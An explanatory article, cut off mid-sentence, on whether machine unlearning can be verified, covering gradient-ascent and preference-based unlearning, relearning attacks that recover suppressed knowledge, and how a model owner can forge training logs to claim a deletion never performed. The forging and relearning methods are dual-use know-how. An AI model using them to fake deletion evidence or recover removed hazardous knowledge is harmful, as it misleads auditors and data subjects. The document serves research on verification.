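# Whether Unlearning Can Be Verified from a Model's Final Weights

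## What it means to remove data from a trained model, and what a verifier sees

Machine unlearning is the removal, or attempted removal, of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Much of the early work responded to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Erasing a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Developers have since used the same methods for other purposes, such as removing copyrighted books from large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Whoever asked for the deletion, or a regulator acting for them, then has to decide whether to believe that it happened. Researchers dispute how much either can tell from the finished model.

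### How training data enters the weights

A neural network computes its output from an input and a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training sets those numbers. A loss function measures how far the model's output on a training example lies from the desired output; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss in many small steps, each computed on a handful of examples, a mini-batch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step as

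$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M_{w}(x_i),\,y_i)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=w_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ is the number of examples in the mini-batch, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are an input and its desired output, and $M_w(x_i)$ is the model's output. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step length. The derivative is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on example $i$ rises fastest, and subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way.

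The examples enter this formula only through their average gradient. The new weights can't be used to tell which examples went into that average, because a different mini-batch with the same average gradient would have produced the same step. Forging means replacing the data in a record of training with other data that gives the same, or nearly the same, updates. Each step also changes the starting point for every later step, so subtracting one example's contribution at the end does not, in general, undo its effect. Two runs on identical data end with different weights if they use different random starting weights or a different order of mini-batches, so "the model trained without this document" is a distribution of possible models.

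### Exact and approximate unlearning

A deletion request splits the training data into the forget set, which must be removed, and the retain set, which is the rest. Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model so that no step behind the resulting model uses the forget set. Partial retraining requires some preparation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes the best-known scheme, SISA, in which the developer divides the data into shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines the results. A deletion then requires retraining only the sub-model whose shard held the data. Even this can be prohibitively expensive, and today's large language models are not made up of small, independent sub-models.

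Approximate unlearning edits a trained model to resemble one retrained without the forget set. The two models may be similar in their weights or only in their behaviour, and a method that achieves one kind of similarity may not achieve the other. Some approximate methods, called certified unlearning, come with a proof that bounds how far the distribution of their outputs can differ from that of an algorithm using only the retain set. Most methods for language models have no such proof.

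Gradient ascent is the simplest of them. It applies the training step above to the forget set with the sign flipped, so the loss rises and the model assigns less and less probability to that text. The loss has no upper limit, and long runs can wreck the model, so developers often add ordinary training on retained data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) minimise the combined objective $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$.

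Preference-based unlearning adapts a technique for teaching chatbots to favour the better of two answers, and treats the forget-set answer as the worse one. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) explain in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that this objective is bounded, which avoids the runaway behaviour of plain gradient ascent. The standard example, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its state before unlearning, and its updates shrink as the unwanted answer becomes less likely relative to that state.

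Neither technique directly optimises for matching the retrained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes that procedures that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent, optimise empirical measures of forgetting, which is a weaker goal than making the model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### Three claims in one word

A developer who calls a model "unlearned" may be claiming that no computation that produced its weights used the forget set. Exact unlearning, if carried out honestly, makes this true by construction. Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning is well defined only as a statement about which algorithm the developer ran.

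The developer may instead claim that the model behaves like one retrained without the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call this goal retrain equivalence. They count it as met when the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a set of test inputs is below a chosen tolerance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for closeness to retraining and find other names for everything else.

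The claim may instead be that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights. This is the claim that matters to someone worried about weapons, who has little interest in which documents the model learned chemistry from.

The three can differ in ordinary cases. Suppose the training data contains a local newspaper article about a shopkeeper's bankruptcy and an entry in a public insolvency register that records the same bankruptcy. The shopkeeper asks the developer to delete the article, and the register entry stays in the data.

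If the developer retrains from scratch without the article, the history and comparison claims are true. The claim about contents is false, because the model has learned about the bankruptcy from the register and will output it when prompted.

Now suppose that the developer does nothing at all. The history claim is false, since the weights came from training on the article. The comparison claim may still be true. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a measure from Vitaly Feldman that shows why. The memorization score of an example $x$ with correct answer $y$, in a training set $D$, is

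$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x)=y] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x\})}[f(x)=y]$$

where $A$ is the training algorithm and $f$ a model that it produces. The score is the gain in the chance of a correct answer that comes from having trained on that very example. If the register alone suffices to teach the fact, the article's score is close to zero, and the untouched model already answers questions about the bankruptcy much as a retrained one would. Thudi and colleagues put the discomfort this causes in terms of a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks: when two friends have lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, may the builder leave the castle alone and hand over the other friend's spare?

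A developer could also edit the model until no prompt or attack can recover information about the bankruptcy. That would satisfy the claim about contents but not the other two, because a retrained model would know about the bankruptcy and the edited weights are still derived from weights trained on the article.

The shopkeeper probably wanted the fact gone, in which case the request covered too few examples. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for the two aims. "Untraining" aims to match a model trained without the listed examples, and "unlearning" aims to match a model trained without any example of the underlying concept, listed or not. An unlearning method in their sense starts from some representative examples and has to generalise to the rest, because in practice nobody may be able to list them all. Without a full list, nobody can train the model that the result is supposed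 to match. Knowledge can also survive when no duplicate of the removed examples remains. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The model had never trained on the target authors, yet it answered direct questions about them correctly at a high rate by relying on regularities in the rest of the data.

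Taken literally, the claim about contents is also one that no model can meet, because further training can teach a capable network almost any fact. A workable standard needs a reference model, one trained without the forget set. Removal then means that the knowledge is no easier to recover than from the reference model. Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge but that it is still easy to recover. Whether a model meets this standard depends on what the forget set includes. A model that reports the bankruptcy can pass if the forget set contains only the article, but it fails if the set also contains the register entry.

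### What a verifier may hold

Each claim calls for different evidence, and verifiers differ greatly in what developers let them see. From least to most, a verifier may have:

1. query access, meaning that the verifier can send prompts to the deployed system and read the answers;
2. the final weights, which the verifier can run, inspect and modify;
3. the weights from before and after the unlearning;
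4. a training log, the record of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), mini-batches and settings from which the verifier can recompute each training step;
5. the ability to rerun the training and unlearning code.

A verifier who can only query a system observes its behaviour but not what produces it. Yoon and colleagues point out that a filter on a chatbot's answers can block disclosure while leaving the weights unchanged. Tiwary and colleagues built a system that drafts its answers with the original model, which was trained on the forget set, and uses the unlearned model only to help decide which drafts to discard. In their tests, an outsider querying this system found it about as hard to tell which data the developer had been asked to delete as when querying a retrained model, even though the original weights were still in use.

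A verifier with the final weights can bypass such filters by studying the model's internal activations or by mounting a relearning attack, which is brief further training to see how fast the knowledge returns. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, assumes an attacker who holds the unlearned weights, the retain set and at most part of the forget set. Such tests provide evidence on the claim about what the weights contain, but they do not reveal how the weights were produced.

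A verifier who also has the original weights can measure how the model changed. For each answer, Tiwary and colleagues subtract the log-probability under the unlearned model from the log-probability under the original and average over the words. They then test how well this gap separates forget-set answers from retained ones. In their scheme, the developer makes this measurement and gives it to the user as evidence of deletion. It is weak evidence of removal, because a model that had only learned to rate the forgotten answers as improbable would also show the gap. For methods that left too small a gap, including gradient ascent, they add another round of training to widen it, so a developer can evidently produce this signal deliberately.

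A training log provides evidence of how a model was trained. To check the log, the verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded step and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The comparison allows for reproduction error, the small difference between two honest computations of the same step on different hardware or software. A log that passes this check may still be forged.

A verifier can build its own reference models only if it can rerun the training code and has the retain set. Otherwise, it must rely on the developer's account of what a retrained model would have done. Rerunning training also takes more compute than any other form of access, and developers choose approximate unlearning to avoid retraining even once.

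### The dispute over gradient-based unlearning

Researchers on all sides report that common unlearning methods leave knowledge that attackers can recover, but they disagree about why. One view, the inherency position, is that gradient-based unlearning applied after training can only suppress knowledge, whatever objective it optimizes.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes gradient ascent and its refinements, including NPO, as "behavioral suppression" for two reasons. First, these methods use a loss measured at the output, so they make certain outputs less likely without reliably disrupting the internal representations that encode the information. Second, learning in a deep network does not break down into separate contributions from individual examples, so a series of local updates is not guaranteed to reach the weights that training without the forget set would have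 produced. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) also finds methods that rely on loss functions or output mappings insufficient, and recommends more drastic measures such as resetting whole layers.

Lee and colleagues report what may be the strongest evidence against relying on a better training objective. They trained a model that had seen the unwanted data to imitate a reference model that had not. Even when the two gave nearly identical outputs, the imitator relearned the material faster than the reference model did. Their remedy is distillation, which trains a fresh or partly randomised network to copy the unlearned one. Since distillation also uses gradient steps, their finding is evidence against starting from the old weights more than against gradient training itself. *DETER* (2026) argues that developers should start even earlier and not leave suppression entirely to interventions after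 pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training.

The rival view is that better objectives could achieve removal. Siddiqui and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) agree that the forget set's influence lies dormant after current methods, but they found that methods which move the weights far from the original resist relearning better, and they wrote that distance into the objective. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) argues that existing objectives suppress behaviour only at the current weights and ignore the gradients that an attacker's later training would produce, which a new objective can target. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) focuses on how unlearning changes a model's representations, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes the effects of its method as "almost irreversible".

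Researchers disagree even about how to label the methods. *SoK* (2025), another survey, classifies gradient ascent as "removal-intended", while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression of outputs. A method's intended purpose doesn't settle whether it removes knowledge. The inherency position implies that no objective, applied by gradient steps to the old weights, will make the forgotten knowledge as hard to recover as it is from a reference model. Its opponents need to produce an objective that does.

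## How the same weights can be reached with and without the data

A verifier who receives a model's final weights might ask whether training on the retain set alone could have produced them. According to Thudi and colleagues, much of the early work on approximate unlearning used a test of this kind, counting a model as unlearned if training without the forget set could produce its weights. They object that training with the forget set can produce some of the same weights. A model with such weights would be both unlearned and not unlearned, and its owner could pass the test without changing the model.

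The idea came from research on sabotage. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who controls only which training examples reach a model and when. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training on mini-batches, updates the model using only each batch's average gradient. The attacker can therefore pick ordinary examples whose average gradient resembles that of a malicious batch, and the model learns the malicious behaviour from clean data. The paper also noted that SGD assumes random sampling, which developers rarely test or enforce. A model owner who wants to avoid a deletion can use the same search to find batches that replace the examples someone wants removed.

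### A model with one weight

Take a model that predicts $y = wx$ and has three training examples: (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3). The loss is the squared error $(wx-y)^2$, training starts at $w = 0$, and the step size is 0.25. Every input is 1, so a step on a batch whose labels average $\bar{y}$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.25 \cdot 2\,(w_t - \bar{y}) = \frac{w_t + \bar{y}}{2}$$

Each step moves the weight halfway to the batch's average label. The table gives the weight when the owner uses the same batch three times in a row.

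| Batch used at every step | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3), (1,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| (1,2), (1,2) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| (1,1), (1,2) | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.3125 |
| (1,3), (1,1), (1,1), (1,1) | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.3125 |

Suppose the owner trained on the batch in the top row and someone now asks them to delete (1,3). The owner can keep the model and hand over a record that lists (1,2) twice at every step, and every number in that record is correct.

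An owner who actually retrained, using both remaining examples at every step, would end at 1.3125. The untouched model predicts 1.75 for an input of 1. With more steps, the untouched model would approach 2 and the retrained model 1.5. So (1,3) still clearly influences the untouched model, even though a training path without (1,3) leads to exactly the same weight.

In the bottom row, a batch with one copy of (1,3) and three of (1,1) also has an average label of 1.5, so training on it reproduces the honest retraining run exactly. An honest owner therefore can't prove from the weight 1.3125 alone that (1,3) wasn't used.

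The forged record depends on drawing (1,2) repeatedly, which is possible if the owner samples with replacement. If the rules forbid repeats within a batch, a batch of two from the two remaining examples must contain one of each, and the forgery fails. The definition of forgery in *zkUnlearner* (2025) allows the substitute batch to differ in size from the original, so one copy of (1,2) per step is enough.

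Some runs have no substitute. If the owner's first batch had been (1,3) twice, the weight would have reached 1.5 after one step, but no batch made from (1,1) and (1,2) can take it past 1 in that step.

### Valid logs and the forging map

Thudi and colleagues state the general case in terms of training logs. Write a log as pairs $(w_i, x_i)$ of a checkpoint and the mini-batch used on it, and let $g(w, x)$ be the weights that the update rule produces from $w$ and $x$. A log is valid if every step satisfies

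$$d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \tau$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\tau$ is the verifier's tolerance for reproduction error. They treat a valid log as necessary and sufficient for saying that a model could have come from a dataset. It is necessary because honest training leaves one behind, and sufficient because it spells out a series of updates that leads to the weights. They place no restriction on how often or in what order a log may use the data, and they note that later work could add one. The second row of the table passes only because of that omission.

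A forging map takes each log of a dataset $D$ that is valid with zero error and replaces its data with data from another dataset $D'$, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. The new log must be valid within the tolerance. If such a map exists, $D'$ forges $D$. If there is also a map in the other direction, the two datasets are forgeable. In a deletion dispute, $D'$ is the retain set, and only the map from $D$ to $D'$ matters. The owner needs to forge only the log of the run that took place, not every possible log.

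If $D$ and $D'$ are forgeable with zero error, training on either one can reach the same set of models, given the same starting weights and update rule. The map from logs on $D$ to logs on $D'$ leaves the checkpoints unchanged, so any weights that training on $D$ can reach also appear in a log on $D'$. The reverse map gives the converse. Thudi and colleagues also prove that two datasets are forgeable with zero error exactly when they can produce the same sequences of checkpoints.

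For example, suppose we train the one-weight model on each of two datasets, using the whole dataset at every step. One dataset is (1,1) and (1,3), and the other is two copies of (1,2). The datasets have no example in common, yet they always give identical models if both runs use the same starting weight, step size and number of steps. The original three examples and the two left after deletion are not related in this way, and the run that began with (1,3) twice is a counterexample.

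Logs of this kind come from proof of learning, a scheme that lets developers show they did the work of training a model. The suspect in that setting is a thief who has only the final weights and would have to invent a plausible history from nothing, which is hard because small errors build up over a training run. In a deletion dispute, the suspect is the model's owner, who already has the true log and needs to change only the steps that used the forget set. The verifier restarts each check from a recorded checkpoint, so errors in the forged steps never accumulate.

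Thudi and colleagues conclude that if approximate unlearning means having weights that training without the data could have produced, an owner with a forging map already meets that definition without changing the model. They also conclude that if exact unlearning means retraining, the owner can present the forged log as proof of retraining without having done it.

### Why large batches help a forger

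Near-duplicates are the easiest substitutes. If changing an example alters the update by at most $L$ times the size of the change, any replacement within $\tau/L$ of the original passes the check. In the one-weight model with one example per batch, changing the label changes the update by half as much. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore let the owner replace (1,3) with (1,2.98). A dataset can also be varied enough that, for any update another dataset gives, it has a batch that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call such a dataset a "universal" forger and acknowledge that building one could be difficult.

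Their main theorem needs neither near-duplicates nor special variety. It needs averaging. Fix a checkpoint $w$ and draw examples independently from some distribution. The update from one example is then random, with mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of the variances of all the individual weights. The learning rate is part of the update, so smaller steps mean a smaller $\sigma^2$. Averaging over a batch $\hat{x}$ of $b$ examples keeps the mean and divides the total variance by $b$. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance from the mean, gives

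$$\Pr\big(\lVert g(w,\hat{x})-\mu\rVert \ge e\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(w,\hat{x})-\mu\rVert^2}{e^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,e^2}$$

If $q$ is the right-hand side, the update from the batch that the owner wants to replace lies within $e$ of the mean update with probability at least $1-q$. The probability that none of $n$ candidate batches from the other dataset gives an update within $e$ of the mean is at most $q^n$, so at least one does with probability at least $1-q^n$. When both events happen, the two updates are at most $2e$ apart by the triangle inequality, so $e$ is half of the matching error that the theorem allows.

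A single step therefore succeeds with probability at least $(1-q)(1-q^n)$. To forge a whole dataset, the substitution has to work at every step of every log. With at most $m$ steps per log and $\alpha$ logs, the theorem's bound is

$$\big[(1-q)(1-q^n)\big]^{m\alpha}$$

where $q$ now uses the largest $\sigma^2$ found at any checkpoint. If $b$ grows and everything else stays fixed, $q$ falls to zero and the bound rises to 1. The reason is simple. Two large batches from the same source have nearly the same average, so either can stand in for the other, whatever the individual examples contain.

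To illustrate how strict the theorem's requirements are, let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $e = 0.1$, consider only one log, and assume enough candidate batches that $q^n$ is negligible.

| Batch size $b$ | $q$ | Bound for one step | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 95,000 | 0.00105 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

Even if a batch size almost guarantees that one step can be forged, it gives almost no guarantee that a hundred steps can all be forged. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, although they all use the same candidates. Adding the steps' probabilities of failure instead avoids that assumption and raises the batch size needed for a 0.9 bound to 100,000.

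These figures are guaranteed minimums, so forging may still succeed when they are low. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, and a real forger compares candidates directly with the batch to be replaced, without needing both to fall near the mean. A verifier therefore can't use the theorem to show that a particular log is safe.

The number of possible logs is a bigger problem for the theorem. A dataset of 60 batches, used for 100 steps in any order and with repeats, has $60^{100}$ possible logs, a number with 178 digits. No practical batch size gives a useful bound for all of them together. But the owner has to forge only one log, so the single-log figures fit an actual dispute better.

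A more serious limit is the assumption that both datasets come from the same distribution. This may be nearly true when a developer deletes one customer's records from millions of similar ones, but it is false when the developer deletes every document on a dangerous subject. The retain set then contains nothing on that subject, so its average gradient is different. Larger batches don't help in that case, because the batch averages from the two datasets converge to different values.

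Large batches make it easier to reach the same weights without the forget set, especially when that set is a tiny part of each batch. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) notes that replacing one example in a batch of $b$ changes the average gradient by $1/b$ of the difference between the two examples' gradients. If gradients are bounded, almost any replacement will stay within a fixed tolerance once the batch is big enough.

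Thudi and colleagues read the same fact more favourably. They suggest that a run that other data could have produced is a very average one and may leak little about any particular example. If so, an owner who does nothing might sometimes do little harm. But this is not a safe assumption, because in the one-weight model the untouched weight differs visibly from the retrained one.

### From some datasets to all of them

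The paper's broadest claim rests on a further theorem. Suppose the owner can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data from a distribution in which each example has probability zero. Then, for every positive tolerance, almost every dataset $D$ is contained in a larger finite dataset that some disjoint finite dataset forges. The two datasets can be disjoint because new draws from such a distribution never repeat an old example.

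The proof enlarges $D$ until the batches are big enough, then finds an entirely different dataset to imitate the result. The theorem therefore does not cover removing one example from $D$, and it guarantees nothing to an owner whose dataset is fixed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that nobody can sample indefinitely, and that only finitely many images exist when pixel values are discrete.

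The theorem guarantees that forged updates match the original ones to within any chosen positive tolerance, not exactly, although *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) describes the two trajectories as identical. Two datasets are guaranteed to share the same reachable models only when the error is zero. With a positive tolerance, a forged log shows that each step, restarted from its own checkpoint, lands near the next recorded checkpoint, but not that a run on the substitute data would finish at the recorded weights.

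In the one-weight model, suppose the substitute batches have an average label of 1.9 where the originals had 2. Each step that the verifier checks then misses the recorded weight by 0.05, but a real run on the substitutes would give 0.95, 1.425 and 1.6625, finishing 0.0875 away from the recorded 1.75. The drift can never exceed 0.1 in this model, but it may keep growing in a deep network.

Thudi and colleagues close the gap by noting that computers store weights with finitely many digits, so weights that are close enough are stored as the same numbers. This is right in principle, but their bound then requires an impractical amount of data. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $e = 10^{-7}$, a 0.9 guarantee for a single step requires a batch of $10^{15}$ examples.

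They conclude from the theorem that unlearning for mini-batch SGD "is not well-defined over the logs (and thus the models)" of finite datasets. A general definition must work for every dataset. But whatever tolerance the verifier picks, some dataset can be forged using a disjoint one, and the log then can't be used to tell which of the two the owner trained on. The final weights are only part of the log, so they can't be used to tell either.

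This argument is sound as a point about definitions, with the reservation about positive tolerances. If "unlearned" means "reachable without the data", the word can't settle anything about a model that is reachable both with and without the data. The argument is much weaker as a claim about what verifiers can find out, because it depends on the order of events. In the theorem, the verifier fixes a tolerance before the problematic dataset appears. In a dispute, the dataset and the log already exist when the verifier chooses the tolerance. With a finite retain set and a cap on batch size, the owner has finitely many substitutes for each step, and one of them has the smallest matching error. Unless that error is zero, a strict enough tolerance will expose the forgery. But the verifier can't set the tolerance below the reproduction error, or honest logs would fail too. Whether the verifier can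 detect the forgery therefore depends on which of the two errors is larger, which has to be measured.

Thudi and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They concede in a footnote that they have shown only that forgeable datasets exist, not what they look like. They also allow that a verifier might reasonably accept a log-checking scheme that withstands every known attack.

Better checks on logs would not help a verifier who has only the final weights. Without a log, the owner's account doesn't have to match any recorded steps, so the owner can claim any starting point, batches and number of steps. Only the bottom two rows of the table apply to this verifier, where two different training histories produce the same weights.

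### Reachable weights and likely weights

Two training histories that can produce the same weights may not be equally likely to do so. Suppose the owner of the one-weight model has committed to training for three steps, each on two examples drawn at random with replacement. With only (1,1) and (1,2) available, the weight ends at 1.75 only if all six draws give (1,2), which has a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. With (1,3) also available, several combinations of batches end at 1.75, and their probabilities add up to 59/729, or about 8.1%. A final weight of 1.75 is therefore about five times as likely if (1,3) was in the training data, so the final weight alone provides weak evidence that it was. If the owner followed this procedure, a final weight above 1.75 would prove that (1,3) was in the data, since the other two examples can't produce one.

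Dixit and colleagues similarly distinguish between solving for substitute data and drawing it at random. In linear regression without a constant term, the examples whose gradient exactly matches a given nonzero gradient lie on curves, which have zero volume in the space of possible examples. A random draw will therefore almost certainly miss them, but a forger can find one by solving the equations. At $w = 0$, for instance, (3,1) has the same gradient as (1,3), because the error multiplied by the input is −3 in both cases. At $w = 1$ the two examples push the weight in opposite directions, so a forger would need a new substitute at the next step.

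They also explain why an owner might be tempted to forge a log instead of retraining. In one of their constructed examples, a one-weight model whose loss has two minima, changing the first of 20 training examples from −0.5 to 0.2 moved the final weight from near −2 to near 2. Retraining can therefore produce a quite different model, and forging a log avoids both that risk and the expense of retraining.

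Courts and regulators are used to weighing likelihoods, so a verifier could ask how often these weights would arise without the data instead of whether they could, but that frequency is hard to estimate. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) examine the accusation that a developer trained on someone's data. They argue that convincing evidence must be unlikely to turn up if the developer did not use the data. To measure how unlikely it is, the accuser would need models trained without the data, and for a large model nobody outside the company knows the exact training set or can afford to retrain. A verifier of unlearning faces the same obstacle. The five-to-one ratio was easy to calculate only because the procedure was known and the model had one weight.

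Thudi and colleagues also answer the appeal to likelihood. Some definitions of unlearning compare distributions of weights, not single models. They argue that an owner with a forging map can make these distributions agree by sampling the substitute data so that each forged sequence of batches has the combined probability of all the original sequences that the map turns into it. In the one-weight model, the rule "always draw (1,2)" raises the probability of reaching 1.75 from 1/64 to 1.

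The reply is formally correct, but such a sampling rule is rigged, since an owner would arrive at it by working backwards from the model that the deletion was meant to change. It defeats a definition that allows any sampling rule, but not one that fixes the rule in advance, such as uniform random draws from the retain set. Under a fixed rule, likely weights can again be distinguished from unlikely ones. The verifier must then know that the owner followed the rule, and the final weights do not record how the owner drew the batches. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that developers seldom enforce random sampling even for their own purposes.

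### Unlearning as a property of the algorithm

Because of the forging results, Thudi and colleagues define unlearning only at the level of the algorithm. They say an owner who claims to have unlearned something must give the verifier both a procedure that removes the data's effect and auditable evidence of having carried it out. They compare this with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Its guarantees also apply to the algorithm, not to any one result. They accept that certified unlearning offers rigorous guarantees about models, but an auditor would still have to confirm that the certified algorithm was the one that ran.

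Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, accept that users can't confirm a deletion by inspecting the weights and turn to procedures that users can check. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies forging to disputes over whether an example was ever used. An owner who trained on the example could deny it and produce a substitute log as support, using the same technique that could support a false claim of deletion.

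Alkhatib and colleagues start from the same theorem but conclude that, because owners can forge a training history, unlearning should be defined by a model's outputs instead. The owner picks a test that marks each output as admissible or inadmissible. The unlearned model must give admissible outputs with probability at least $1-\alpha$ on the kind of data to be retained, and inadmissible outputs with probability at least $\beta$ on the kind to be forgotten. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the number of logs.) Anyone with labelled examples of both kinds can check the claim without a training log, which could be forged.

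Their output-based definition avoids forging but answers a different question. They acknowledge that data protection law is mainly concerned with how a company processed someone's data, and that a promise about outputs may not satisfy it. Their guarantee also assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those in the test, and an adversary can choose inputs that don't. And a model could meet the definition while its weights still held the forgotten material, a risk they leave to a separate line of research. The forging theorem counts only against the idea that a model is unlearned because some training run without the data could have produced its weights. It gives no reason to base a definition on outputs rather than algorithms.

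Read that way, the theorem supports the paper's conclusion better than its introduction. In the introduction, Thudi and colleagues write that the result invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning. In the conclusion, they ask whether they have put all earlier progress in jeopardy and answer "Not exactly." An approximate method may still bring a model close to what honest retraining would usually give, but its developer can't prove this by showing that the final weights are reachable.

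They leave it to other researchers to redefine unlearning, perhaps by restricting training so that substitute examples are harder to find, and to check whether "training without the data point" is a sound definition. Forbidding changes to a log would achieve little, since the owner can write a new one. Permitting only one training run might work but would be hard to enforce. Verifiable computation, which proves that a stated calculation took place, would establish which examples went into each step. But an owner could still run that calculation on substitute examples chosen to reproduce the old model, so an auditor would also need to know where the examples came from and who chose the batches.

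## How closely other data can imitate real training steps

A verifier can catch a forged training log only if the matching error is larger than the reproduction error. The matching error is the distance between the next recorded checkpoint and the weights that a substitute batch produces. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly on small image classifiers.

### The first measurements

Thudi and colleagues tried forging on LeNet5, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s, and MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In each of 100 trials, they picked a random checkpoint and a random image to delete, then searched among batches of the other images for the batch whose update was closest to the recorded step. With 1,000 images per batch, the matching error was always about $10^{-6}$.

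Batch size affected the error far more than anything else they varied, as their theorem about averaging predicts. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as batches grew to 1,000, and more slowly after that. Searching a larger pool of digits reduced the error only modestly. When they restricted the search to 1,000 digits, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They took this as a sign that an owner could claim to have deleted most of the data.

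They called the results initial and concluded that forging is practical at tolerances far below 1. But they did not measure how much two honest computations differ, so it is unclear whether $10^{-6}$ is small.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* extended the method from single deletions to whole datasets. It reports that an owner could deny having used at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This reportedly took about a thousandth of the computation needed to repeat the original search for every example.

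Those percentages rest on a lenient standard. The paper allows the model in the forged account to differ slightly from the real one, on the grounds that a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a model trained on a given example, would produce the same results for both. A verifier who recomputes the steps would apply a stricter standard.

The method failed for outliers, which are examples unlike the rest of the data, and the paper proves that it must fail on them when the model is linear. This is somewhat reassuring for people who ask for deletion, because unusual records are the ones a model is most likely to have memorized individually, and the model's owner will find their use hardest to deny.

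### How far apart honest computations land

Suliman and colleagues made the missing comparison. They trained four small models on images, tabular data and text, recomputed every saved step ten times, and recorded the largest distance between the recomputed and original checkpoints.

Honest runs of the same computation can give different results because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The software that runs neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs) briefly times different versions of each operation to pick the fastest, and these versions add numbers in different orders. Developers can turn off these speed tests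 and train in a slower, deterministic mode.

For LeNet on MNIST, with 100 images per batch and standard 32-bit numbers, the largest reproduction errors were of these sizes:

| Mode | Same GPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

An error of $10^{-8}$ is roughly the gap between 0.1 and the next number the 32-bit format can store, so an honest recomputation on the same GPU reproduces the checkpoint almost to the last digit. Deterministic mode removed the error on the same GPU but did not help across GPUs, because different hardware can still add numbers in a different order.

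Batch size changed the reproduction error by at most a factor of ten. Numerical precision mattered more. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. With the 16-bit format float16, LeNet's largest error rose to about $9 \times 10^{-6}$, and with bfloat16, which is also 16-bit but keeps fewer digits, it rose to $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$. For a larger image network with 5.7 million weights, the bfloat16 error was $6 \times 10^{-4}$.

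Suliman and colleagues then ran the published forging methods against the same logs. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the matching error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in every 32-bit and float16 test, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the reproduction error would have caught all of these forgeries.

For LeNet in 32-bit numbers, the matching error is at least 10,000 times $10^{-8}$, or $10^{-4}$. Thudi and colleagues had reported $10^{-6}$ for the same kind of network, with the same data and learning rate, but their search also drew whole new batches. Suliman and colleagues do not explain the difference. How much this difference matters depends on the hardware. An error of $10^{-6}$ is a hundred times too large to pass on the original GPU, but it is about the size of an honest error between two different GPUs in deterministic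 mode.

### Replacing a single example

A deletion request often concerns one example, and the owner can then leave the rest of each batch alone. The average gradient then changes by only $1/b$ of the difference between the deleted example's gradient $g$ and its substitute's gradient $g'$, so

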